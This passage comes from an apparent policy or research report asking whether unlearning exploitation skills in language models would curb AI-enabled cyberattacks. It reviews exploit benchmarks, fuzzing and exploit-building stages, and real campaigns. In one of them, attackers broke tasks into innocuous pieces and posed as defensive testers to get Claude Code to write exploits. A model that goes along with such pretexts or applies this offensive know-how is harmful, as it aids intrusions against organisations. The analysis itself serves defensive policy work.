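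Weaker models get stuck partway through an attack. GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, kept pace with Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that its data can't show whether a model stalls because it lacks the cyber skill for the next step or because it can't sustain a long plan. Running the stalled model with a toolkit such as Incalmo would help distinguish these explanations. If it then got past the obstacle, it had probably stalled for lack of cyber skill. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) reports that the frontier models of mid-2026 broke into realistic web applications and made progress through company-like networks, but their results varied widely from run to run and they struggled with the long chain of steps after a break-in.

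Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026), in *Big Enough to Break Out*, looked more closely at what stops such agents. They compared an older version of PentestGPT, in which a person runs the commands the model proposes, with a newer version that runs by itself. The older version used Kimi K2.5, an open model, on ordinary university hardware, and the newer one used Claude Opus 4.8. The targets were three well-known practice machines. The agents were allowed to run a public exploit for a flaw they had identified, but not to use a scanner that automates most of the assessment.

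Opus 4.8 took over all three machines in every trial. Kimi took over the easiest machine in all five trials but failed on the other two. It completed 7 of 14 steps on one of them, and 7 and 9 of 14 in two attempts on the other. The model and the scaffold changed together, so the experiment can't show which made the difference. The targets are also single machines with public solutions that both models may have read in training. The experiment does show that a strong model in 2026 could finish attacks of this length without prewritten attack steps, although the newer scaffold still gave it a good deal of structure. In that scaffold, one copy of the model chose each task, another carried it out, and ordinary software checked the evidence and kept the records.

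Lovelace and colleagues suspected that the agents failed because they forgot earlier findings, so they gave both versions a store of notes on what the agent had already examined. The notes did not improve the results. They nearly tripled the time the model spent reasoning in each cycle in the older version, which was tested with notes only on the easiest machine. In the three failed runs by Kimi, the agent usually had the information it needed but didn't act on it. In one, it found a file whose name was the password, tried the file's contents instead, and spent about ten cycles guessing passwords. In another, it treated the description of a CVE as exploit code.

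The researchers then ran Claude Opus 5 three times against a longer target, a practice machine called Enigma. The agent used all 60 decisions in each run without getting in. It kept dividing the same two exposed services into smaller pieces to examine and test. It never repeated a task exactly, so it hadn't forgotten its earlier work. In two of the runs, it never attempted an exploit.

Lovelace and colleagues attribute these failures to planning, but that word may cover two different problems. An agent that can't decide which finding to pursue may be bad at committing to a plan, but it may also lack a human tester's experience of which findings usually lead somewhere. Unlearning, if it works as intended, would leave the general ability to plan alone but could remove that experience. PentestGPT's store of notes supplies none of it, while Incalmo's route search supplies some by listing the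 paths that known flaws open up.

The researchers propose next running several models in the same scaffold on a target with no published solution. Because Kimi K2.5's weights are public, such a test could compare the original with a copy that has unlearned exploitation skills, each with and without a toolkit. This would directly measure the share of lost skill that the toolkit restores, although unlearning in a model of that size takes far more hardware than in the small models used in most unlearning studies.

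## New vulnerabilities: what fuzzers and debuggers supply and what the model must supply

Incalmo and TermiAgent could spare a model the work of exploitation because people had already written the exploits. Nobody has written an exploit for a new vulnerability, so an attacker has to find the flaw and build one. More general tools help with this. Fuzzers search for inputs that make software crash, and debuggers show what happens inside a program as it runs. Both are free, and ordinary programmers rely on them, so an AI developer can't expect to keep them away from an agent.

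### How a fuzzer finds crashes

Most modern fuzzers repeat a short loop, often thousands of times a second. The user supplies a few valid inputs, such as small image files if the target is an image viewer. The fuzzer picks one, changes it at random and runs the target on the result. Extra code in the target records which parts of the program ran, a measurement called coverage. If the changed input reached a part that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer keeps it as a starting point for further changes. It also saves every input that causes a crash, and discards the rest.

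A fuzzer needs far fewer attempts if it keeps the inputs that reach new code. Suppose a program rejects any file that doesn't begin with a particular four-byte code, and checks the bytes one at a time. Each byte has 256 possible values, so guessing all four together would take about 256⁴, or 4.3 billion, attempts on average. With coverage, the fuzzer detects a correct first byte immediately, because the program moves on to its next check. The fuzzer keeps that input and only has to find the next byte. If it always changed the right byte, it would need about 4 × 256 = 1,024 attempts.

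None of this requires understanding the file format or the error that causes a crash. Many memory errors cause no visible crash, so testers usually add a sanitizer, a checker inside the program that stops it at the first illegal use of memory. An attacker's target doesn't have a sanitizer, and *ExploitGym* had to rebuild its ordinary application programs without them, because a program that stops at the first violation can't be exploited any further.

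Someone also has to write an entry point, a short program that passes the generated data to the code under test. Entry points already exist for much open-source software. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs fuzzers continuously on widely used projects, and its entry points are public. A model without any offensive skill could run them, but other people can too, and the project's own fuzzers have probably already found the easiest crashes.

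Fuzzers also miss flaws that don't show up as crashes. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) studied flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Flaws in V8's just-in-time compiler, which translates JavaScript into machine code while a page is running, rarely caused a crash. They make the compiler produce wrong code, which neither sanitizers nor a comparison of crashes before and after the patch reliably reveals.

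Smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold money, show the same problem more clearly. A contract that pays the wrong person may run without any error, so a fuzzer that looks only for crashes would miss the flaw. To find it, a model has to work out from the code what the contract should not allow. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, gave models 12 contracts whose flaws became public after the models' training data ended. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but did not release generally, was the only model to exploit all 12, with eight attempts at each, and it took $35 million in simulated funds.

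### From a crash to an exploit

A crash shows that an input can trigger a flaw. As Cheng and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that an attacker could use the flaw to cause harm. Some crashes are useless because the program stops before the attacker has changed anything important. With others, the attacker has to turn an accidental change in memory into one they can control.

ExploitBench divides this work into five tiers. The attacker reaches the flawed code, triggers the flaw, gains controlled access to some of the memory of the browser engine, V8, extends that access to the rest of the process, and finally runs code of their own. Defences make the later tiers harder. Software typically loads its code and data at new random addresses on each run, so an attacker first has to make the program reveal where things are. V8 also has a sandbox that isolates the memory where a web page's objects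 are stored, so an attacker who controls that memory still has to escape the sandbox.

In one *ExploitGym* case, a fuzzer supplied a five-line script that failed an internal check in a test version of V8. In the normal version, the script caused only a harmless error message. GPT-5.4 worked out which property of the script mattered and rewrote it so that the normal version read memory it should not have. The model then used that flaw to read more memory, find the addresses it needed and take control. With address randomisation and the sandboxes switched on, it could no longer take control.

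Fuzzers can't identify which of their crashes are worth this effort. On ExploitGym's V8 targets, agents had more success with flaws people reported than with those found by ClusterFuzz, Google's automated fuzzing system. The researchers suggest that people tend to report the more serious flaws, whereas fuzzer crashes are often shallow.

### Debuggers and automatic exploit generators

A debugger pauses a program and shows its memory and the values the processor is using. Someone building an exploit can use it to check, rather than guess, whether an input overwrote the intended part of memory and by how much it missed. They still have to know which part of memory to overwrite and what to try after a miss. Unlearning should leave a model able to use a debugger, because programmers need one to fix ordinary errors, but it may remove the knowledge of what to look for when building an exploit.

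Automatic exploit generators go further and try to write the exploit. The early systems AEG (2011) and Mayhem (2012) treat the program's operations as a set of equations and search for an input that would make the program run the attacker's code. Such a system could supply the whole missing skill, much as a packaged exploit does, but *ExploitGym* notes that these systems often rely on strong assumptions, for example that the flaw belongs to a particular class, that certain defences are off, or that the memory layout is known in advance. Modern browsers and operating systems seldom meet those conditions. *ExploitBench* requires language models to do this work with the defences switched on.

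### Naptime and the AI Cyber Challenge

Early evidence suggested that tools mattered a great deal. In June 2024 Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, described Naptime, a scaffold that gave a language model a code browser, a debugger, a way to run Python scripts and automatic checking of its answers. The team tested it on a Meta benchmark of small programs with deliberate memory errors. The best score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on the buffer overflow tests, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, and from 0.24 to 0.76 on a harder set of memory errors.

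Part of the gain came from letting the model reason at length and make several independent attempts. The programs were tiny, and the earlier scores came from tests where models couldn't run anything. The models evidently had most of the necessary knowledge but lacked a way to check their calculations. An unlearned model would have the debugger but not that knowledge, so Naptime's results are weak evidence of how much skill it would recover.

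The AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, tested whole systems on real software. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams' systems worked without human help to find and repair flaws that DARPA had planted in open-source projects. Together they found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

The finalists combined fuzzers and models in different proportions. Trail of Bits, which came second, built its system around conventional fuzzing and used language models to generate better starting inputs and write repairs. Theori, which came third, used language-model agents to look for flaws in the code and construct the triggering inputs, with fuzzing in a supporting role. Team Atlanta won with a mixture of fuzzing, program analysis and language models. DARPA scored each system as a whole, so the scores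 can't be divided between fuzzer and model. Still, Trail of Bits and Theori both placed high with very different designs, which suggests that fuzzers and models can partly replace each other in finding flaws. The contest did not test whether this is also true of exploitation, because a team could prove a flaw with an input that triggered a sanitizer.

### Nine models with the same debugger

ExploitBench comes closer to isolating what the model contributes. Lee and Brumley gave nine models the same 41 V8 flaws and the same tools, which included the source code, ready-built versions of V8, a debugger and a coverage tool. Each model also received the patch that fixed the flaw and had 300 turns, each consisting of one round of reasoning and one tool call. The table counts the flaws on which a model reached each stage in at least one of three attempts:

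| Model | Triggered the flaw | Gained access to engine memory | Got beyond the sandbox | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nearly all the models reached the flawed code for nearly all the flaws, a step that mostly required reading the patch. The differences between models grew at each later stage. Every model had the same debugger, so it can't explain why one model exploited 18 flaws to run its own code and the others exploited none that way. The 300-turn limit doesn't explain the gap well either, because the weaker models often stopped making progress long before they reached it.

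Changes to the scaffold had smaller and less predictable effects. When prompts urged the models to keep going or to test what they had so far, GPT-5.5's count for engine memory rose from 13 to 22, but Gemini's fell from 16 to 8. In OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, GPT-5.5 ran its own code on one flaw, at about a fifth of the usual cost per attempt.

Lee and Brumley also saw little sign that the successful models were copying published exploits from memory. The models did draw on general techniques from their training data, such as typical patterns for a class of flaw and ways to turn such a flaw into memory access. Unlearning would aim to remove this knowledge. An agent could look some of it up, since V8 researchers publish their methods, but applying a method to an unfamiliar flaw is harder than repeating a fact.

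This skill also extends beyond what people have published. For one flaw, the public exploits worked only some of the time, and Mythos Preview built one that worked almost every time. Lee and the author of an earlier exploit had privately discussed the same plan but dismissed it as too complex, so no exploit database could have supplied Mythos Preview's version.

The ExploitBench flaws are all patched, so they only stand in for new vulnerabilities, and the patch shows the model where to look. ExploitGym, which supplies a crashing input and by default withholds the patch, provides some evidence about flaws that nobody pointed out. With safeguards and standard defences off, Mythos Preview captured the flag on 226 of ExploitGym's 898 targets and GPT-5.5 on 210. The success counts given earlier, 157 and 120, include only attacks that used the intended flaw. In the others, the model used a different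 flaw, often a more useful one it had noticed nearby and in a few cases one it had found by running a fuzzer. Some of these other flaws may already have been public, because the targets are old versions of the software.

Standard defences stopped most of these attacks. The researchers turned the defences on and repeated the successful attacks that had used the intended flaw. Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45, GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21, and GPT-5.4's from 54 to 3. The other four models fell to zero. *ExploitGym* supplied no specialised exploitation tools, and its researchers say that adding some might raise success rates.

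They also found that Claude Opus 4.7, whose cyber skill Anthropic had tried to reduce, succeeded on 7 targets, while its predecessor, Opus 4.6, succeeded on 15. In the logs, Opus 4.7 often decided early that a flaw was impossible to exploit. It spent an average of 14 minutes on each target, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. The score doesn't distinguish a model that lacks the skill from one that gives up early, and a tool that supplied the missing skill would not help a model that gave up.

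### Opus 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's own tests compare models that it says it did not train on cyber tasks with its most capable cyber models. Claude Mythos 5 came out in June 2026, Opus 5 in July and Mythos 5.1 in September. These are the main results, all with safeguards off:

| Model | OSS-Fuzz: found something | OSS-Fuzz: full exploits | Firefox 147: full exploits | ExploitBench: full exploits in 410 runs | CyScenarioBench: solved |
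|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 61.5% | 0 | 8.8% | 2 | 24.4% |
| Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 | 52.4% | 99 | 33.7% |
| Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 | 88.4% | 132 | 47.0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 | 98.0% | 222 | not reported |

In the OSS-Fuzz test, a model gets a fuzzing entry point for fully patched software and must find a flaw without hints, then develop it as far as it can. The test has about 830 entry points from 228 projects. A crash from a memory error counts as finding a flaw, and the top grade requires taking over the program's flow of execution. Opus 5 matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but earned the top grade on 4 targets, while Mythos 5 earned it on 13. These numbers are small. If the two models were equally good and each success were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in twenty.

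The 61.5% figure for Opus 4.8 comes from Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5. The Opus 5 card gives 38.5%. The two figures add up to 100%, so 38.5% is probably the share of targets on which Opus 4.8 found nothing.

The Firefox test measures exploitation more directly because it supplies the crashes. A model receives 50 crash categories that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147, and has to work out which are usable and develop one into an exploit. It makes five attempts for each category, 250 in all. The test uses the browser's JavaScript engine without the outer sandbox that would normally contain it.

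Partial success means gaining control of some of the values the processor is using. Opus 4.8 got at least that far in 172 attempts and completed the exploit in 22 of them (13%). Opus 5 reached that point in 218 attempts and completed 131 (60%), and Mythos 5 reached it in 225 and completed 221 (98%). The models differed much less in reaching partial success than in completing the exploit.

The gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 was much smaller at reproducing crashes than at building full exploits. In CyberGym, a model gets a general description of a known flaw and must produce an input that triggers it. Opus 4.8 succeeded on 78.1% of the tasks and Mythos 5 on 83.8%. On Firefox, Mythos 5 was ten times as likely as Opus 4.8 to build a full exploit. Anthropic has since dropped CyberGym because the best models score too close to the maximum to be told apart.

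CyScenarioBench, made by the security company Irregular, mainly tests how well models choose and coordinate the steps of an attack. The attacks have several dependent stages and take place in simulated networks that include defensive monitoring and employees with varying security awareness. The scenarios are private and newly written, so no model could have read a solution. Opus 5 again trailed Mythos 5 on the nine scenarios Anthropic used, 33.7% to 47.0%, so its weakness isn't confined to writing exploits.

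Results were closer on ExploitGym, where Opus 5 came near Mythos 5 when each attempt had two hours but fell behind with six, as the blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 5*. In Anthropic's version of this test, the model under evaluation also judged whether its exploits had used the intended flaw, so small differences are unreliable.

### Simulated networks with known weaknesses

The UK AI Security Institute found almost no difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 on its simulated networks. Opus 5 took over The Last Ones, a simulated company, in 8 of 10 attempts, and Mythos 5 did so in 6. No model has completed Doing Life, a similar network with antivirus software on every machine and some other basic protection. Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23 in its best attempt, one further than any earlier model, but it completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5.

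A third network, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system. Only Mythos Preview has completed it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Opus 5 completed more steps on average than Mythos 5.

The weaknesses in these networks are outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. An agent can exploit them with existing tools and methods, so a model that is worse at building exploits loses little. If that explains the result, it supports the pattern seen with TermiAgent and Incalmo, where skill at writing exploits mattered little once the flaws were known and the tools were available.

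The networks may also be too easy, or the attempts too few, to reveal a difference. Equally good models could easily score eight and six out of ten. Even Mythos Preview's own score on The Last Ones has changed. In April 2026 AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported 3 complete attacks in 10 attempts, and by June the figure for the same model was 6. Epoch AI, a research group, attributes some of the conflicting claims about Mythos Preview to tests of an earlier version. It also notes that models scored near the maximum on several early benchmarks, which hid the gap in exploit development between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

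AISI's networks have no active defenders, and its software records alarms without acting on them. The agent also starts with access to the network. An attacker who had to break in through well-maintained software might need a new vulnerability, and the difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 could matter in that case.

### How much does cyber training explain?

As mentioned earlier, these gaps may exist because exploit building takes practice on cyber tasks. Some evidence fits this explanation. Opus 5 set new records in several tests of coding and office work, and on many tasks it comes close to Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5 but stronger safeguards. A general weakness in programming would therefore be a poor explanation for a gap as large as the one on Firefox.

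But Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* says that the company also avoided training Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. Without such training, the share of full Firefox exploits rose by 43.6 percentage points from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. Opus 5 is still 36 points behind Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, the number of full exploits rose from 2 to 99, and Mythos 5 has 33 more. General improvement in one generation added more exploit skill than whatever distinguishes Opus 5 from Mythos 5.

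The comparison with Mythos Preview also counts against relying on omitted training to limit a model's exploitation skill. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of its skill at finding and exploiting flaws. Three and a half months after Mythos Preview was announced, Opus 5 averaged 10.14 of the 16 ExploitBench flags, slightly more than Mythos Preview's 9.90. Mythos Preview was still clearly ahead on Firefox, where it produced full exploits in 70.8% of attempts.

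Cyber training may not be the main difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5. Opus 5 costs half as much to use as Fable 5, and Anthropic doesn't rate it as more capable overall. Mythos 5 pulled ahead on ExploitGym only with more time, which could reflect an ability to sustain long pieces of work. Mythos Preview showed the same ability in an earlier six-hour test, where it kept adding successes well beyond the two-hour mark, while Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes. A difference in this ability could explain Opus 5's weaker result on CyScenarioBench as well as a lack of cyber training could.

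The similar scores for finding flaws should also be read with some caution. Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 all found something on 79% to 80% of the OSS-Fuzz targets, even though Mythos 5.1 is much better at exploitation. The test may have a ceiling near 80%, perhaps because the remaining targets contain few flaws that a model could reach from the entry point. If so, Opus 5 could be further behind at finding flaws than its score suggests.

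Mythos 5.1 strengthens the case that finding and exploiting vulnerabilities are separate skills, because only its exploitation score rose. It built 222 full ExploitBench exploits, against 99 for Opus 5, and failed on only 5 of the 250 Firefox attempts. Yet Anthropic wrote in the same system card that it had yet to see the model develop novel offensive capability. Most of its tests start from a known crash or a patch, so the model does not have to work out where to look.

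Opus 5 is therefore an uncertain stand-in for a model without exploitation skill. Unlearning would remove much of what Opus 5 has presumably read about exploits, so an unlearned model might trail Mythos 5 by more than Opus 5 does. The unlearned model might make up the difference through general ability, as Opus 5 did relative to Opus 4.8, but that depends on how much of Opus 5's gain came from applying techniques it had read about.

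### AISLE's argument for the system over the model

In April 2026, the month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the security company AISLE argued that the system around a model matters more than the model. It reported that small, cheap models could recognise the kind of flaws Anthropic had cited as evidence of Mythos Preview's skill. If AISLE is right, removing skill from the strongest models achieves little, because attackers can put a weaker model into a better system.

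AISLE sells such a system, so it gains if customers believe this. Anthropic has the opposite interest, since it sells the strongest models. A more specific objection is that AISLE's test showed the small models the relevant code. Finding a flaw in V8 means searching millions of lines, and much of the difficulty is choosing where to look. A model given the right function only has to explain what is wrong with it.

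AISLE's approach addresses this, at least in principle. Software can cut a program into pieces and show every piece to a cheap model, so the model never has to choose which ones to examine. The amount of checking left then depends on the number of false alarms. If a program has 10,000 functions, one of them flawed, and the model wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones, it will produce about 100 false reports for one real flaw. For memory errors, sanitizers can separate the real reports from the false ones, because they confirm a flaw once someone has an input that triggers it. Producing that input takes some skill, but even Haiku 4.5 triggered 5 of the 41 ExploitBench flaws once it had the patch.

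The evidence on finding flaws supports AISLE's position fairly well. Two of the top three teams in DARPA's contest relied heavily on fuzzing or program analysis, and Opus 5 matched Mythos 5 on the OSS-Fuzz targets. For known vulnerabilities, Incalmo and TermiAgent show even more clearly that a good system can make up for a modest model.

So far, the argument fails for building exploits against well-protected software. On ExploitBench, a better scaffold added one full exploit to GPT-5.5's record, while Mythos Preview built full exploits for 18 flaws with the plain scaffold. A different system might narrow the gap, especially one with more specialised exploitation tools than the debugger that ExploitBench provided. But AISLE's test covered only recognising a flaw in code that someone else had selected, so it offers no evidence that a small model could get from there to a working exploit.

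## Evidence from real attacks

Since late 2003, Metasploit has let people who can't write exploits run ones written by others. If packaged code can replace exploitation skill, attacks on a flaw should become more common once someone packages an exploit for it. Researchers can check this using data from attack sensors that security companies run on networks around the world.

### Packaged exploits and the number of attacks

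Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019), in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, set out to predict which published flaws attackers will use. They took 25,159 vulnerabilities published between June 2016 and June 2018 and looked for signs of exploitation in data from four security companies:

| Vulnerabilities | Number | Share exploited within a year |
|---|---|---|
| All | 25,159 | 3.7% |
| With exploit code on Exploit-DB | 2,212 | 16.5% |
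| With an exploit in a framework | 283 | 37.1% |

The frameworks were Metasploit and two others. Part of the difference would exist even if packaging had no effect, because attackers and the people who write exploits for a framework both prefer flaws in widely used software that give an attacker full control.

Jacobs and colleagues adjusted for some of this with a statistical model that included the software's maker, the type of flaw and the number of references in its CVE record. After adjustment, code on Exploit-DB multiplied the odds of exploitation by about 4.5, and a framework exploit by about 7.4. A factor of 7.4 would raise the average flaw's 3.7% chance of exploitation to about 22%. In the unadjusted figures, the odds for flaws with a framework exploit were about 17 times those for other flaws, so other characteristics, including the presence of code on Exploit-DB, explain much of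 the raw difference. The model did not include how many machines run the software, so the true effect of packaging may be smaller still.

The sensors may also exaggerate the link between public exploits and attacks. Most recognise an attack by its signature, a pattern written for a particular exploit. A flaw without a signature appears never to have been attacked, and signatures are presumably easier to write when the exploit is public.

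A later version of the scoring system used data on 192,035 vulnerabilities. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, report that the sensors recorded exploitation attempts in December 2022 against 60.5% of the vulnerabilities with a Metasploit module. But those made up only 14.9% of all the vulnerabilities under attack that month. For the rest, attackers must have found code elsewhere or written it. These figures include failed attempts and attempts on machines that didn't have the vulnerability. The sensors also can't distinguish attackers from researchers, although the team believes researchers cause little of the activity.

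Flaws with public exploit code account for a much larger share of attacks than of exploited flaws. Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction* (2021) covers almost 60,000 flaws published from 2017 to 2020, of which attackers exploited 3.7%. Public exploit code existed for about a third of the exploited flaws. That third drew nearly 15 times as much attack activity as the rest, across six times as many organisations, so about nine tenths of the recorded activity involved flaws with public code. Among flaws that let an attacker run commands remotely, the difference in activity was nearly 30-fold.

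Criminals seem to need very few exploits to launch large numbers of attacks. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018) reports that exploit kits, bundles of ready-made exploits that criminals trade, drive millions of attacks with at most ten exploits each. It also reports that attackers reuse the same exploits for almost two years before replacing them on a large scale.

### Attacks before and after a release

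The timing of attacks is better evidence of cause and effect, because publishing an exploit doesn't make the flaw itself more attractive. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 1* found that detected attacks increase fivefold once exploit code is out. Kenna's report, the seventh in the same series, compared flaws whose exploit code appeared before the patch with flaws whose code appeared after it. Attacks came 98 days earlier, on average, in the first group.

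Kenna Security found that owners took 63 days on average to patch when exploit code came out before the patch, compared with 53 when the patch came first, so early code did not appear to speed up patching. Detection signatures also arrived later when the code came first, which is evidence against the idea that early code only helps defenders notice attacks sooner. Kenna concluded that early release helps attackers, and claimed to have ruled out every other explanation. However, it did not rule out the possibility that some flaws attract both exploit writers and attackers. Someone may also publish code before a patch exists because attacks have already begun.

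Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging component used by much Java software, shows how fast attackers can react. *Unraveling Log4Shell* (2025) reports that a security firm saw mass scanning for the flaw within two hours of its details appearing on GitHub in December 2021. Within five days, the web company Cloudflare was detecting about 400 exploit attempts a second. But Log4Shell was easy to exploit and extremely widespread, so attackers would have wanted to exploit it even if nobody had supplied the code.

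In an older paper, *Empirical Study of the Impact of Metasploit-Related Attacks*, Ramirez-Silva and Dacier (2007) looked for traces of Metasploit's exploits in four years of records from about 50 sets of honeypots, decoy computers that log whatever attackers do to them. To learn what traces each exploit leaves, they ran it against a copy of their honeypots in a laboratory. Attacks with similar traces peaked the day after an exploit's release and largely stopped within another day or two. Some exploits were in use shortly before their release.

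The two researchers concluded that well-organised groups watch for new releases and immediately try them across the internet. They had expected the work of novices, which would have built up over several days as word spread and then tailed off. Their method partly produced the early burst they saw, because the main search kept only traces whose busiest day fell within five days of a release. A second search without that requirement also found a burst just after release, though in only 80 groups of traces. If their reading is right, packages mainly helped people who already knew how to run large attacks.

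### More exploit code without more attacks

Anthropic created something closer to an experiment in April 2026, when it gave a group of large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own and open-source software. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared these firms with Chinese firms, which never had access, and with 26 other large firms, which did not have it at first. The firms with early access disclosed many more flaws after the launch, and the number of their flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds relative to the 26 other firms.

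Attackers exploited about 6.5 of the flaws these firms disclosed each month within three months of disclosure, both before and after the launch. The scoring system that began with Jacobs and colleagues' 2019 paper rated the additional flaws as likely to be attacked as earlier ones. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the flaws with the best expected return. With so few exploited flaws, the data can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall.

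So extra exploit code seems to change which flaws people attack more than how many they attack. An AI agent might raise that number by doing the work that takes up an attacker's time, even if every exploit it runs comes from a library. Two campaigns in which attackers used AI models give some idea of how the work divides in practice.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its coding agent, to try to break into about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

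The group's scaffold split each attack into small jobs that looked legitimate on their own, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and passed them to copies of Claude. The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms carrying out defensive tests. The scaffold kept track of the attack and decided when to move to the next phase. In the Incalmo experiments, by contrast, the model chose the steps and prewritten software carried them out.

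Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the move from exploration to exploitation, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take. In one sequence, Claude scanned a target, found a flaw, wrote an exploit and, after a person approved it, used it to get in. This took Claude one to four hours and the person two to ten minutes. In another, Claude extracted a database and sorted its contents by intelligence value, which took Claude two to six hours and a person five to 20 minutes.

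The operation relied "overwhelmingly" on open-source penetration-testing tools, including network scanners, database exploitation frameworks and password crackers. The group's own code mostly connected these tools to Claude. Anthropic concludes that attackers now get their capabilities more from combining ordinary tools than from technical invention.

Despite that conclusion, the sequence above suggests that an unlearned model might not have been able to run the campaign. Claude itself wrote an exploit for the target's flaw, which a scanner or password cracker could not have done. An unlearned model with the same tools might have mapped the network and, once inside, tested passwords and sorted the stolen data, because those jobs need mostly general ability. But it might never have got inside unless a packaged exploit happened to work. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the intrusions began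 with an exploit that Claude had written, so it is unclear how much the whole campaign depended on this skill.

Claude was also unreliable. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. The security company Irregular emphasizes the human role more than Anthropic does. Its *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes the campaign as a model making a skilled team faster and more effective, while people remained responsible for targets, checking and key decisions. By this account, the operators' experience could have made up for gaps in the model's skill, and a beginner with the same scaffold might have got much less out of it.

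Attackers have since relied less on people. According to Happe and colleagues, JadePuffer, the first documented ransomware operation run entirely by a language model, came to light in July 2026, and attackers also used an open-source scaffold to hack Thailand's finance ministry autonomously. An attack with no human operator could still depend heavily on packaged exploits or hardly at all, so judging what these cases imply for unlearning would require a breakdown of the tools and code used.

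### A low-skilled attacker and 600 firewalls

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) gives such a breakdown for a much less skilled attacker, a Russian-speaking individual or small group probably motivated by money. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, the attacker took over more than 600 FortiGate devices in more than 55 countries. These devices are firewalls that many organisations also use to let staff connect remotely.

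The attacker looked for FortiGate devices whose management pages were open to the internet, tried commonly reused passwords, and got in where a password was the only check. Amazon saw no exploitation of flaws in the FortiGate software. The devices' settings contained more passwords and described the networks behind them. The attacker used this information to enter victims' networks and ran well-known open-source tools there. In several organisations, this was enough to steal the passwords of every account on the network. The attacker also targeted backup servers, which often precedes ransomware.

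The attacker used at least two commercial AI services throughout. One wrote the attacker's tools and planned the attacks, and the attacker used the other for help moving through a particular network. The attacker once gave a model the complete layout of a victim's network, with working passwords, and asked for a plan to reach more machines. The models also wrote scripts to sort the stolen settings, automate connections and collect results. Amazon judged one of the main tools crude and likely to fail in unusual conditions.

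The attacker got stuck once simple methods stopped working. The attacker's notes record repeated failures to exploit published flaws because the owner had installed the patch, the necessary port was closed, or the flaw didn't affect that version of the operating system. AWS found that the attacker couldn't compile custom exploits, debug failed ones or change approach creatively. The notes on one victim describe its key systems as "well-protected". When a target was difficult, the attacker moved on to an easier one.

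Removing exploit-writing skill from the models would probably have done little to prevent this campaign. The break-ins relied on passwords rather than exploits, and most of the scripts required only ordinary programming. Also removing knowledge of how to move through a network might have weakened the attacker's plans, unless the models could look the techniques up.

The attacker failed against patched systems, even though the models presumably still had whatever exploit-writing skill they had learned in training. The cause could have been the models' own limits, their refusals or the attacker's inability to use their advice, and Amazon's account doesn't establish which. An agent that ran the commands and corrected its own mistakes might have got further than one person following a model's instructions. If so, the difference between an intact model and one with its exploitation skill removed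 would matter more than it did here.

### Which attacks become public

None of the models in these cases is known to have undergone unlearning. The FortiGate campaign shows that common tools and weak passwords are enough for many attacks, and the espionage campaign shows that such tools can do a large part of a more ambitious attack. These cases don't show whether an unlearned model would have managed either campaign. Answering that would take a comparison like the recovered share.

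Public cases are also a poor sample of real attacks. If someone connects a model to Metasploit and fails to break in, there's no victim to notice and usually no report. Amazon reports that the attacker compromised 600 FortiGate devices but doesn't state how many the attacker tried. The Anthropic report does give both the number of targets and an approximate number of successes, which suggests that most attempts failed.

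The sample also overrepresents careless attackers. Amazon learned so much because the attacker had left plans, victims' details and source code on a publicly accessible server. More careful attackers, who may also be better at writing their own exploits, are less likely to be documented in such detail. Like the missing failures, this bias makes ready-made tools look more sufficient than they are.

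Other gaps in the evidence may hide successful attacks that relied on tools. Anthropic can see only the use of its own models, and an attacker who runs an open model on a private computer leaves no records with a provider. AWS points out that finding the open-source programs on a network doesn't prove a break-in. There is no good way to estimate whether hidden successes outnumber hidden failures.

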